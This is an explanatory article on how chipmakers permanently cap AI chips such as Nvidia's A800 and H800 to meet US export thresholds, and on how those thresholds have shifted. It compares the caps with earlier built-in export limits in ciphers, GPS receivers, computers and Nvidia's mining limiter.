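# Performance limits fixed in AI chips and the changing export thresholds they were built to meet

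## How a limit is fixed in a chip and how export thresholds are defined

In late 2022 Nvidia, the American chip designer, began offering customers in China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower links to other chips, which kept it under a new US export threshold. A year later the US government introduced a rule that set no limit on those links, and the A800 needed a licence just as the A100 did. The A800s already in Chinese data centres kept their slow links, although the new rule no longer required them, because the limit was permanent. An Nvidia spokesperson had said that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed it", in a statement carried by Euronews (2022).

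An AI chip is a processor with many small arithmetic units that multiply and add numbers in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the faster ones to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and sets the thresholds, which are numbers at or above which a chip needs a licence or its exporter faces stricter review. AI chips are listed under entry 3A090 of its control list. For most of that time BIS has reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, so a company that wanted to keep selling there needed a chip below the thresholds. Switching off part of a finished design is much quicker than designing a new chip, which takes years.

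### Switching off part of a chip

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia made the A800, H800, H20, L20, L2 and GeForce RTX 4090D by disabling either channels between chips or computing cores, and Intel did the same to make its China versions of the Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max. Disabling cores reduces a chip's computing power, while disabling channels only slows its exchange of data with other chips.

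Chipmakers usually make such a limit permanent with fuses. A fuse on a chip is a microscopic strip of conducting material, one of many in a small array. During factory testing, the maker sends a much stronger current than normal through selected strips, which shifts or breaks the material so that they conduct poorly from then on. (A variant, the antifuse, starts as an insulator, and a high voltage forms a conducting path through it.) Each strip stores one bit, 0 if intact and 1 if blown. Whenever the chip powers up, a circuit reads the array, and the values keep particular blocks off, for instance by withholding the clock signal a block needs to work.

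Chipmakers began fixing limits in their chips for commercial reasons rather than to meet export rules. A large die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, often has a few defects, and a maker can fuse off the faulty units and sell the rest as a working chip. The same step lets a company sell one design at several speeds and prices.

Blowing a fuse physically changes the chip, and no signal can rebuild the strip, which lies under layers of wiring in a sealed package. Intact fuses can still blow, so a limit set this way can become tighter later if the design leaves spare fuses and a way to reach them. It cannot become looser unless engineers planned for this before manufacture by wiring in a second fuse to cancel the first, which allows one reversal.

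A reversal of that kind would have defeated the purpose of the A800. The October 2022 threshold applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" links of 600 gigabytes per second or more, as quoted in *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a digest of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. On a plain reading, that wording covers a chip with a removable cap, so the rule pushed Nvidia towards a limit it could never lift. Nvidia's assurance that nobody could program the A800 past the limit closely matches the rule's wording. The company's statement did not describe the mechanism, but fuses are likely, given the claim that the limit is permanent.

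A limit can also be adjustable, set in firmware or by a licence. Firmware is software that the maker stores in the device, and a well-protected chip checks the maker's digital signature before running it. Anyone who holds or steals the signing key, or finds a flaw in the check, can raise or lower the cap after sale. A licence here is a signed code that unlocks a function, often for a set term. Nvidia similarly sells some of its data-centre software on subscriptions of one to five years. Since 2024, several groups have proposed designs in which the chip itself would enforce an export condition, and these mostly depend on adjustable limits.

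Intel used both methods on its 2021 Alder Lake processors to disable a vector extension, a set of instructions for working on many numbers at once. According to CSET, Intel first disabled the extension in microcode, low-level code that the processor loads at start-up, and later physically fused it off. Before the fusing, a different version of the microcode could restore the extension, but afterward no version could.

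A fixed limit helps regulators because the results of a test before export stay valid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the specifications of certain chips, using a sample from each shipment, before the shipment leaves for China. The results hold for as long as the chip works if fuses set those specifications, but only until the next update if firmware sets them.

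### The quantities in the rules

BIS measures computing power as total processing performance, or TPP. The definition from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), in the rule that caught the A800, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter adds this up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry, by convention, counts this as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. Multiplying by it puts chips that work with short, less precise numbers on the same scale as chips that work with longer, more precise ones.

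The A100 makes a convenient example, because it lies just over the line. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide from the server maker, gives the A800 a peak of 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and states that the A100 differs only in the speed of its links. The 624 already counts each multiply-accumulate as two, so MacTOPS is 312:

TPP = 2 × 312 × 8 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

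At 16 bits the chip performs half as many operations per second, 312 trillion, and the product is again 4,992. Its best rate at 64 bits is only 19.5 trillion, which would give 1,248, but the exporter must use the highest value at any precision. The guide also lists doubled speeds for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip skips many of the entries because they are zero. BIS counts only the speed for dense matrices. Using the sparse speeds would raise the A100's TPP to 9,984.

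The October 2023 rule used the same threshold of 4,800 as the first test. A year earlier Thea Kendler, then the BIS assistant secretary for export administration, had described that test as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (300 × 16 = 4,800), together with links of 600 gigabytes per second. She stated in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) that the restriction covered only chips that met both conditions. The A100 met both, with 312 trillion operations per second and links of 600 gigabytes per second, so slowing its links was enough to take it outside the restriction.

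Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die on the chip made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing processes. The A100 has one such die of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from getting round the TPP threshold by using a larger number of small chips to match the performance of a restricted one.

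Disabling a unit with a fuse lowers a chip's TPP but not its die area, since the unused silicon still counts, so its performance density falls too. The table starts from the A100 and applies the October 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips, assuming an unchanged clock speed. Only the top row is a real product. The thresholds defined an upper tier of chips, which needed a licence, and a lower tier, which could go to China if the exporter notified BIS and the agency did not object.

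| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Position under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, as sold | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Upper tier |
| A quarter of units disabled | 3,744 | 826 | 4.53 | Lower tier |
| Half of units disabled | 2,496 | 826 | 3.02 | Lower tier |
| 52% of units disabled | 2,396 | 826 | 2.90 | Outside 3A090 |
| New chip of half the size, all units working | 2,496 | 413 | 6.04 | Upper tier |

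The half-disabled chip and the half-sized chip do the same amount of arithmetic per second, but only the half-sized one needs a full licence. A designer aiming at the Chinese market therefore does better to disable part of a large die than to design a smaller one. This wastes factory capacity, because each capped chip takes as much capacity to make as an uncapped one but delivers only a fraction of its performance.

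TPP is a theoretical maximum that chips rarely reach. CSET points out that the calculation assumes data is always in place when the arithmetic units need it. Two other quantities describe how fast the data actually arrives.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate, in gigabytes per second, at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters most in training a large model, when hundreds or thousands of chips split the work and must keep passing intermediate results to one another. The Bureau of Industry and Security now counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including the ordinary bus to the rest of the computer but excluding connections to other chips in the same package. By that count, the A100 has 664 gigabytes per second and the A800 has 464, of which 400 is over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, and 64 is over the bus.

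Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory. It matters most when a finished model is answering users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly to produce each reply. The official term is "total DRAM bandwidth", after the type of memory chip, and it covers memory both inside and outside the package. Exporters must include in this total any memory traffic they do not count as interconnect bandwidth, so all of it is counted under one definition or the other. The A800 has 1,935 gigabytes per second as a plug-in card and 2,039 as a server module. Its designers did not change this figure, because no threshold in 2022 referred to it.

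### Four ways a fixed limit can lose its reason

If the threshold rises after a chip has been permanently capped to meet it, the chip is slower than the law requires, and its owner has paid for computing capacity that is now legal but can't be used. For ordinary computers, the level below which most destinations needed no licence had risen from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, an older unit of computer performance, by October 2023. A computer capped at 29 would have been running at about two-fifths of the new limit. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review to exports to China of AI chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to a list of conditions. The full-speed A100 is far below both limits.

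The threshold can also fall, which leaves the existing cap too loose. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 was not controlled under 3A090 in 2022, however fast its links were. From late 2023 it was controlled unless that performance was spread over more than 2,900 square millimetres of silicon. BIS said it made the change because it had learned of chips below the old parameters with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. In principle fuses handle this case well, since blowing more of them tightens the limit. In practice this works only for chips still in the maker's warehouse, because the owner of a chip already in a Chinese data centre has no reason to cooperate.

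An export rule may also change which quantity it restricts. A cap built to meet the old rule then no longer exempts the chip, but still slows it. The A800's limit held, but Nvidia had capped the links and left the TPP at 4,992, so once the link condition was gone, the rule treated the A800 like the A100. Nvidia (2023) listed both in a securities filing among the products the new rule covered. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls Effective Immediately* (2023) reports that the government told the company on 23 October that the controls applied at once to some chips, including the A800. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) is an earlier example of the agency changing its measure.

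Finally, a capped chip can come to do more AI work even if neither the chip nor the threshold changes. Algorithmic efficiency, the AI performance that a given amount of computation yields, rises as researchers find better ways to train and run models. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for some result halves every year. After three years, one capped chip could do what took eight at the start, and it would still comply with the threshold because its TPP would be the same.

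BIS accepts that its thresholds become outdated. In 2023 it told commenters that it might need to re-evaluate the controls' parameters over time, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". An agency can change a threshold in a single edition of the Federal Register, but chips built to the old one stay in use for years.

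### Absolute and relative reasons

Whether a limit has become too tight or too loose depends on its purpose, which may be absolute, to keep some capability out of a rival's reach whatever anyone else has, or relative, to keep the rival behind. Much of the Bureau of Industry and Security's case in 2023 was absolute. It argued that advanced chips are critical to China's work on hypersonic missiles and to the supercomputers that help design weapons of mass destruction. The January 2026 rule leans toward the relative purpose, as it is meant to maintain American "technological superiority". Under one of its conditions, the total TPP of a chip model exported to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

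If a threshold is set for an absolute reason, such as preventing the design of a weapon, it has to fall when better algorithms reduce the computation needed, and every chip fixed at the old level is then too capable. Better algorithms have much less effect on a threshold set for a relative reason, such as keeping a lead over a rival, at least where the methods are public, because both sides gain and the gap between them stays roughly the same. A relative threshold shifts instead as the leader's own chips improve. When the best American chip doubles in speed, a rival's chip could also double in speed without getting any closer to it.

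A stricter kind of relative reason was official policy in October 2022. Kendler said that for advanced chips the United States must stop maintaining merely "relative" advantages, by which she meant the older practice of staying a certain distance ahead, and seek "as large of a lead as possible". The new aim is still relative in the sense used above, since a lead exists only against somebody. But while a policy of staying two generations ahead calls for a higher threshold with each new generation, a policy of seeking the largest possible lead never calls for one, however tight the cap becomes.

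Most of the rules mix these reasons, so the same limit can be too strict for one and too loose for another. Suppose a cap is set at half the speed of the best American chip, and then that best chip doubles in speed while the computation needed for a dangerous result halves. The capped chip now runs at a quarter of the best chip's speed, so a policy of keeping the rival at half would let it run twice as fast. But it can also do the dangerous work in half the time, and a policy of keeping that work out of reach would halve its speed. Blowing more fuses could slow the chip but not speed it up, and only if the owner handed it over.

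## Export limits built into equipment before 2022

Manufacturers had been building export limits into their products for about thirty years before Nvidia slowed the A800's links. In the 1990s most of these limits concerned encryption. Western governments treated it as a military technology and usually allowed a product that encrypted data to be exported only if its key was short. A key is the secret number that unlocks the data, and anyone without it can try every possible number. Each extra binary digit doubles the possibilities, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many.

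The United States dropped most of its limits on key length on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals, firms and other non-government users, generally after a technical review. The rule still excluded seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism. If a company had designed a product for the old limits and the agency had already classified it, the company could lengthen the key and export the result once a corporate official certified by letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. European governments eased their controls at around the same time. Although companies could now upgrade most products with some engineering and a letter, several of the weakest ciphers stayed in use for another fifteen or twenty years.

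### Weak ciphers in phones and radios

In 1998 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed a cipher called GEA-1 for GPRS, an early mobile internet service. ETSI required the cipher to be "generally exportable" and as strong as that condition allowed, according to Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. GEA-1 takes a 64-bit key, but the researchers found that it gives only 40 bits of protection. To test whether this could be an accident, they generated a million random variants of the design, and none came close to being as weak.

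ETSI's brief did not state a permitted strength. A French decree of the same year is a likely source of the figure, since it allowed ciphers to be used and imported without authorisation if an exhaustive search took no more than 2<sup>40</sup> attempts. Whatever the exact rule was, it soon loosened. ETSI defined a successor, GEA-2, about a year later, and a 2001 industry account that Beierle and colleagues quote attributes the improvement to easier export controls.

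The limit built into GEA-1 in 1998 was still going into new phones twenty years later. ETSI banned phone makers from including GEA-1 in 2013, but when Beierle and colleagues tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, with modem chips from five manufacturers, all six still supported it. The industry's certification scheme began offering a test for its absence only in January 2021, after the researchers had reported the problem.

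The phone makers could have removed the GEA-1 cipher with a software update, but they had little reason to. In a survey of 100 network operators that the researchers cite, none gave GEA-1 priority, so it went unused in nearly every phone and neither makers nor customers noticed it. It was still a risk, because an attacker could push a phone that supported the weak cipher into using it. *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), a press release from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where several of the researchers work, describes the risk today as small because most traffic now runs over newer networks and has a further layer of encryption.

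TEA1, another ETSI cipher, had more serious consequences because its users depended on it. It is part of TETRA, a 1995 radio standard used by police forces, railways, power companies and others in more than 100 countries. TETRA originally had four ciphers for different kinds of customer. Emergency services could use TEA2 in Europe and TEA3 elsewhere. TEA1 was for general commercial use and for buyers that governments would not allow to have anything stronger. Few networks adopted TEA4. All four ciphers have 80-bit keys, and ETSI kept their workings secret.

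Three researchers at the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue recovered the ciphers from a radio and published their analysis in *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023). They concluded that the designers of TEA1 had "deliberately weakened" it. One step in the cipher reduces the 80-bit key to 32 bits, which an ordinary laptop can search in under a minute.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed the reason in the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that with the full 80 bits "it wouldn't be exportable". He thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded to claims of that kind by using a 1998 consumer laptop to break the cipher.

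ETSI (2023) formally replied that export regulations determine the strength of the encryption and that the result was not a "backdoor". Wouter Bokslag, one of the researchers, rejected this in an interview with Dark Reading, a security news site, because as far as he knew nobody had advertised TEA1 as weaker than the other ciphers. Bokslag's argument is stronger, because Murgatroyd himself told Zetter that manufacturers knew the real key length and the public did not, so a water company buying radios could not have taken it into account.

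It is harder to say when the limit in TEA1 stopped serving its purpose. The American rule of 2000 still required licences for most exports of strong encryption to foreign governments, and governments are typical TETRA customers. Murgatroyd also described western European companies that were refused permission to sell TEA3 abroad and supplied TEA1 instead. In those sales the limit still served its intended purpose. But Midnight Blue found that TEA1 was also still used in Europe. A European railway or power company using TEA1 could not switch to TEA2, which ETSI licensed only to public safety authorities, so it had a cipher weakened for export even though its radios had never left Europe.

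ETSI released three replacement ciphers in October 2022, 27 years after the original standard, but they do little for radios already in service. Midnight Blue lists firmware patches for some other flaws it found in TETRA but none for TEA1. It advises users either to add their own end-to-end encryption, which ETSI also recommends, or to assume that anyone can listen. Zetter pointed out to Murgatroyd that operators of pipelines and power grids often cannot afford end-to-end encryption.

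### Export-grade encryption on the web

Secure web pages use a protocol called TLS (SSL in older versions), which lets a browser and a server choose an encryption method they both support. In the 1990s, these methods had to include some that American companies could export. The "export-grade" methods capped a number used to agree on a key at 512 bits, but otherwise worked like the full-strength ones.

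In March 2015, fifteen years after the United States changed its rule, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned the web for sites that still accepted export-grade encryption (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*). Of the million most popular sites, 539,000 offered secure connections, and 8.4% of those, about 45,000, still supported the type of export-grade option the researchers were studying. Most had it because it came with their software. The most common 512-bit number used for this option was added to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the export limit ended. The researchers found that number on about 564,000 servers.

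Adrian and colleagues discovered a protocol flaw that let an attacker between browser and server force a normal connection down to export grade. They named the attack Logjam. Server operators had considered the old export option harmless because modern browsers never requested it. The attack exposed people who had never owned an export product, including Americans, whom the original rule was never meant to affect. Browser makers responded by making browsers reject the short numbers used in export-grade encryption.

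The ciphers all lasted well beyond the rules that shaped them, but this is weak evidence of how long a capped AI chip will stay in use. Communication needs the same method at both ends, so every manufacturer has a reason to keep an old option as long as someone else's equipment might need it. Makers of other chips have no such reason to support a chip's capped links. A weakened cipher also harms its user's security, usually without any sign that something is wrong, whereas a slowed chip takes longer and uses more electricity. Its owner can measure that loss on every job and weigh it against the price of a replacement. A buyer of the A800 could also read the limit in the product's specifications, which nobody could do with TEA1.

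The evidence about removal does apply to AI chips. Engineers could have deleted GEA-1 and the export-grade web options with ordinary updates, and by 2000 the law allowed it. Both stayed in place until outside researchers got them removed. A limit set in software can be lifted, but someone needs a reason to lift it, and for years nobody had a reason to lift these.

### Speed and altitude limits in GPS receivers

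A GPS receiver that works at missile speed could help guide a missile, so governments put fast receivers on their lists of controlled goods. Inside GNSS, a satellite navigation trade magazine, summarised an older version of the US munitions list as covering receivers designed to produce results "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater" (about 18,300 metres and 514 metres per second). Manufacturers programmed ordinary receivers to stop reporting a position beyond those values. Engineers still call these cut-offs CoCom limits, after a Cold War committee of Western governments that coordinated export controls until 1994.

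The State Department's revision of the American text took effect on 31 December 2016. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated*, the vast majority of civil receivers fall outside the new munitions entry and come under the Commerce Department's milder rules. Inside GNSS's *ITAR Controls on Military GNSS Receivers Updated* puts the new speed figure for military receivers at 600 metres per second. Kim (2022), in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, explained to a government advisory board that the Commerce Department uses the same figure for civil receivers. The figure applies only to receivers designed or modified for airborne use, and no altitude limit accompanies it.

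Some makers added the new limit without removing the old one. *What does the GPS firmware do with the acceleration / speed*, a page from the wireless module vendor Inventek Systems, describes firmware that stops reporting above 600 metres per second at any altitude, and also above 1,000 knots when the receiver is higher than 60,000 feet. At 550 metres per second and an altitude of 20 kilometres, only the old limit stops such a receiver from reporting.

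Other makers set limits tighter than any rule required. The old text joined speed and altitude with "and", so it did not cover a receiver that worked at great heights only at low speeds. *Use and care, Cocom limits*, part of Trimble's manual for a receiver used on construction sites, describes output that stops above either 1,000 knots or an altitude limit. A receiver with this "or" limit would stop reporting its position on a weather balloon, which climbs to about 30 kilometres but drifts far too slowly to resemble a missile.

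Quectel, a Chinese maker of wireless modules, gave its LG290P receiver, a product of the 2020s, a stricter altitude limit than the export rules had used. In *LG290P altitude limit*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer who signs as mag complained that the receiver stopped at 10,000 metres. Airliners cruise at about that height, so the customer's record of holiday flights had gaps. Quectel's staff cited 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots as the international limits, although those figures had left the American munitions list several years earlier and the module's cap was only a little over half that altitude. They suspected that the hardware could go higher, checked, and sent the customer test firmware that raised the cap.

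Chipmakers have the same incentive to leave a margin. A limit that is too loose can bring a penalty for illegal exports, while one that is too strict brings at most some complaints, so a cautious engineer picks the stricter reading of the rule. An overly strict limit in firmware is easy to correct, at least for customers who think to ask. If the limit had been set with fuses, every LG290P would have kept its 10-kilometre ceiling permanently.

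### Computers, which carried no cap

Throughout the same period, the United States controlled exports of computers above a performance threshold. Manufacturers applied for licences or waited for the threshold to rise, which it often did, rather than slowing their machines to stay below it. The threshold was set in Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a weighted count of the operations a computer could in theory perform each second, expressed in millions (MTOPS).

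In 1994 the government raised its threshold for classifying a computer as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. Two years later it sorted countries into tiers. The third tier contained about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India. The table shows changes in the level above which a civilian buyer in that tier needed an individual licence.

| Government action | Level for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
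|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export threshold rose 27-fold in six years, mainly because ordinary machines kept reaching it. Officials could not realistically control machines that were sold in shops everywhere.

Even at that pace, the rules covered a consumer product, the Power Mac G4 desktop computer, which Apple launched at the end of August 1999. Its processor had a vector unit, which worked on several numbers at once and took the computer past 2,000 MTOPS. Under a 1997 law, anyone exporting a computer above that level to the third tier had to give the government ten days' notice, and any of several agencies could then require a licence application. President Clinton had announced in July that the notice level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the same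 law required a six-month wait before the change could take effect. Apple took advantage of the delay with a television advertisement that showed the G4 surrounded by tanks, telling viewers that the government had classified it as a weapon.

The wait ended in January 2000, and Apple could then ship the same computer, unmodified, to the same countries without giving notice. If Apple had fused off the vector unit to get below 2,000 MTOPS, it would have avoided a few months of paperwork, but its customers abroad would have had slower computers for as long as they kept them.

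BIS changed the measure itself in April 2006, when it replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The aim was to predict more accurately how useful a computer would be for problems such as simulating nuclear weapons. For each processor, the exporter multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

APP = 64-bit floating-point operations per clock cycle × clock frequency × weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits are not counted. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 750 billion weighted operations per second. The G4's vector unit, which had made it a "supercomputer" in 1999, handled only shorter numbers and so was no longer counted. If the rest of the processor completed two 64-bit operations per cycle at 500 megahertz, its weighted performance would be 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 billion operations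 per second, or 1/2,500 of the threshold.

When the export formula changes, a computer without a built-in limit keeps its full performance, and only its legal classification can change. A maker who had disabled vector units to lower the CTP of its machines would have gained nothing from doing so after the formula changed in 2006. The change for AI chips in 2022 went in the opposite direction. These chips do most of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP ignores but the measure BIS adopted for them that year counts.

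Waiting worked for computer makers because the thresholds kept rising, so an uncapped machine that needed a licence one year could often be exported without one the next. In 2022, US officials said they aimed to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, which gave chipmakers no reason to expect their thresholds to rise too. A chipmaker in that position loses sales for as long as it waits, so a permanent cap is much more attractive to it than it would have been to Apple.

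### Nvidia's mining limiter and mining cards

The closest comparison with the limits on AI chips is a step Nvidia took for purely commercial reasons shortly before the export rules arrived. In early 2021, people were buying up its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they earned by running a repetitive computation, and gamers could not find any in the shops. Nvidia responded by putting an adjustable limit on its cards for gamers and selling miners a separate line with some functions permanently removed.

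The adjustable limit first appeared on the GeForce RTX 3060 in February 2021. Nvidia's driver, the software that operates the card, detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, while games ran at full speed. A check involving the card's firmware and the chip itself was meant to stop users from removing the limit. In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards.

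The mining cards, which Nvidia called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors, had no display outputs, so gamers had no use for them. The fastest, the CMP 170HX, used the same chip design as the A100. Mining Ethereum depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia left close to the A100's level, but it disabled much of the chip's arithmetic and gave the card a slow connection to the rest of the computer. Sales of the whole line came to about $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022.

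On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which left both the limited cards and the mining cards without a purpose. Users reported that installing a driver Nvidia released in October, about twenty months after the first limited card went on sale, removed the limiter. Owners of mining cards had no comparable remedy. Other cryptocurrencies could use only a small part of the world's idle mining equipment, and the cards lacked a display output, which a driver could not add. The CMP 170HX could still read its memory almost as fast as an A100, but it was a poor substitute because much of its arithmetic was disabled, and many owners sold their cards cheaply.

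The limiter was also the less secure of the two while it was still needed. By May 2022, four months before the switch, miners had software that ran the limited cards at full speed. Nvidia could tolerate that, since the worst result was fewer cards for gamers. An export agency has more to lose than Nvidia did if a limit fails early. It has less to lose if a limit stays on too long, because that mostly harms the chip's owner.

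Nvidia could also drop the mining limiter at any time, because it had chosen both the cap and its purpose. It could not have used the same method on the A800, because the October 2022 export rule also covered chips with a removable cap.

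## October 2022 to October 2023: the limit on links between chips

The words that ruled out a removable cap were part of a two-part test in entry 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added to its control list that October. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

1. It had a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more, or someone could program it to reach that rate. The rate covered traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except traffic with volatile memory, the working memory that empties when the power goes off.
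2. Its TPP, as BIS named the measure a year later, was 4,800 or more.

For both conditions, exporters were to use the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so they did not have to measure anything themselves.

BIS appears to have set the thresholds to cover the A100, which met the first exactly and exceeded the second by only 4%. Several weeks before the rule, Nvidia and its American rival AMD had announced that the government required licences for four of their chips, including the A100 and its faster successor, the H100. At a public briefing, Kendler would not comment on letters to individual companies, but said that the October rule was now the one that applied.

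The test took effect on 21 October 2022 as part of an "interim final rule", which binds exporters immediately but stays open to revision. BIS invited comments on whether "a broader or different scope of control" was needed for these chips. A company that permanently capped a chip to pass the test was therefore relying on thresholds that BIS had already opened to public comment.

### Why link speed mattered for training

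Training a large model on a single chip would take far too long, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory, so developers divide the work among many chips. One way is to give each chip a copy of the model and a different batch of examples. After every step, the chips exchange and average the corrections they have calculated to keep the copies identical. Another way is to split the model so that each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips must then combine their partial results at each layer before starting the next. This takes so many exchanges that developers usually keep it inside one server, where NVLink connects up to eight chips. With either method, the arithmetic units sit idle whenever the exchange is slower than the arithmetic.

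A limit on links therefore slows the training of large models while barely affecting work that fits on one chip. The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card Nvidia launched in the same month as the rule, had a TPP of about 5,300 but no NVLink connection, so the rule did not cover it. Kendler told the briefing that BIS had kept the measures narrow to limit the effect on commerce, and the two-part test fits that description.

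How much a slower link slows training depends on how long the chips spend exchanging data. Suppose a server of A100s takes 100 milliseconds for one training step, spending 90 on arithmetic and then 10 on exchanging data over NVLink. The table shows the same step on the A800, the H100, and the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H100 does arithmetic about 3.2 times as fast as the A100, and its NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second. The H800 matches the H100's speed on the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, but its NVLink carries only 400 gigabytes per second.

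| Chip | NVLink (GB/s) | Arithmetic (ms) | Exchange (ms) | Whole step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A800 | 400 | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| H100 | 900 | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| H800 | 400 | 28 | 15 | 43 |

The A800 takes 5% longer than the A100, and the H800 about 24% longer than the H100. The cap slows the newer chip more because Nvidia had to cut its links further, and because its arithmetic is faster, so the exchange takes up a larger share of the total time. But the H800 still finishes the step in less than half the time of an A100. If exchanges took 30 of the original 100 milliseconds, the H800 would take 59% longer than the H100 but still a third less time than the A100.

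These figures probably overstate the loss, because good training software sends one set of results while the chip calculates the next. NVLink also connects chips only within a server. Traffic between servers goes through network adapters on the ordinary bus, which Nvidia did not slow.

The larger weakness was that the test set no limit on computing power for chips with slow links, so chipmakers could sell each new generation to China at full computing power as long as they kept the links slow. By 2023 Chinese companies could buy, without a licence, a chip that was faster for most purposes than the one the United States had restricted in 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s.

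### What "programmable to have" covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have written the clause about programming with another kind of chip in mind, the field-programmable logic device. These devices leave the factory as arrays of general-purpose circuits, which the buyer connects by loading a configuration, so their transfer rate depends on that configuration. Entry 3A090 listed them among the chips it covered. One commenter pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent speed of communication or calculation and asked how exporters should classify them, a question BIS answered in 2023.

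The text does not limit the clause to those devices. If it did, a graphics processor with a cap in its firmware would have escaped it. The text also does not specify who must be able to program the chip. If only Nvidia held the signing key needed to lift a cap, Nvidia could program the chip to reach 600 gigabytes per second, but the customer could not.

Permanently capping the rate avoided a legal risk. Without the cap, an exporter might have relied on the instruction about brochures to argue that a chip advertised at 400 gigabytes per second should be treated as having that rate. That instruction settles which figure to use for the rate a chip has, but it is much less clear that it settles what rate somebody could program the chip to have. A company that guessed wrong would have been exporting illegally.

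The clause applied only to links. For arithmetic, exporters had to use the highest rate "theoretically possible when all processing elements are operating simultaneously". The rule did not mention elements that the maker had disabled, so anyone wanting to sell a chip with disabled cores had to infer that those cores no longer counted as processing elements.

Official guidance did little to clarify how the rule treated disabled capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), updated that January, explain what counts as a chip factory, which activities of Americans need a licence and how the rule treats products with encryption. They do not discuss the programming clause or disabled capacity. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), issued in December, address disabled capacity only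 indirectly. They confirm that exporters had to count the whole logic die towards a chip's area, but do not explain how to treat the performance of units that the maker had fused off.

BIS evidently accepted that permanently disabled channels did not count under its test. The best evidence is that Nvidia sold the A800 openly for a year and BIS responded by rewriting the test for future sales.

### The A800, the H800 and Biren's BR100

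Nvidia had introduced the A800 to Chinese customers by November 2022 and released the H800 some months later. Intel and AMD reportedly took a similar approach with their own chips, according to *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*, an article in the American trade magazine CRN.

Nvidia cut the bandwidth between chips further than it had to. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes per second each, so the A800's 400 gigabytes per second is equivalent to losing four of them. The test also counted the bus, which adds 64 gigabytes per second. The A800 could have kept ten connections and passed with a total of 564 gigabytes per second, but an eleventh would have raised the total to 614 and made it fail. The H800's bus is twice as fast, at 128 gigabytes per second, so nine connections would have given it a total of 578, compared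 with its actual 528. Like the makers of GPS receivers, Nvidia left a margin, and because the cap was permanent, customers could not recover the difference later.

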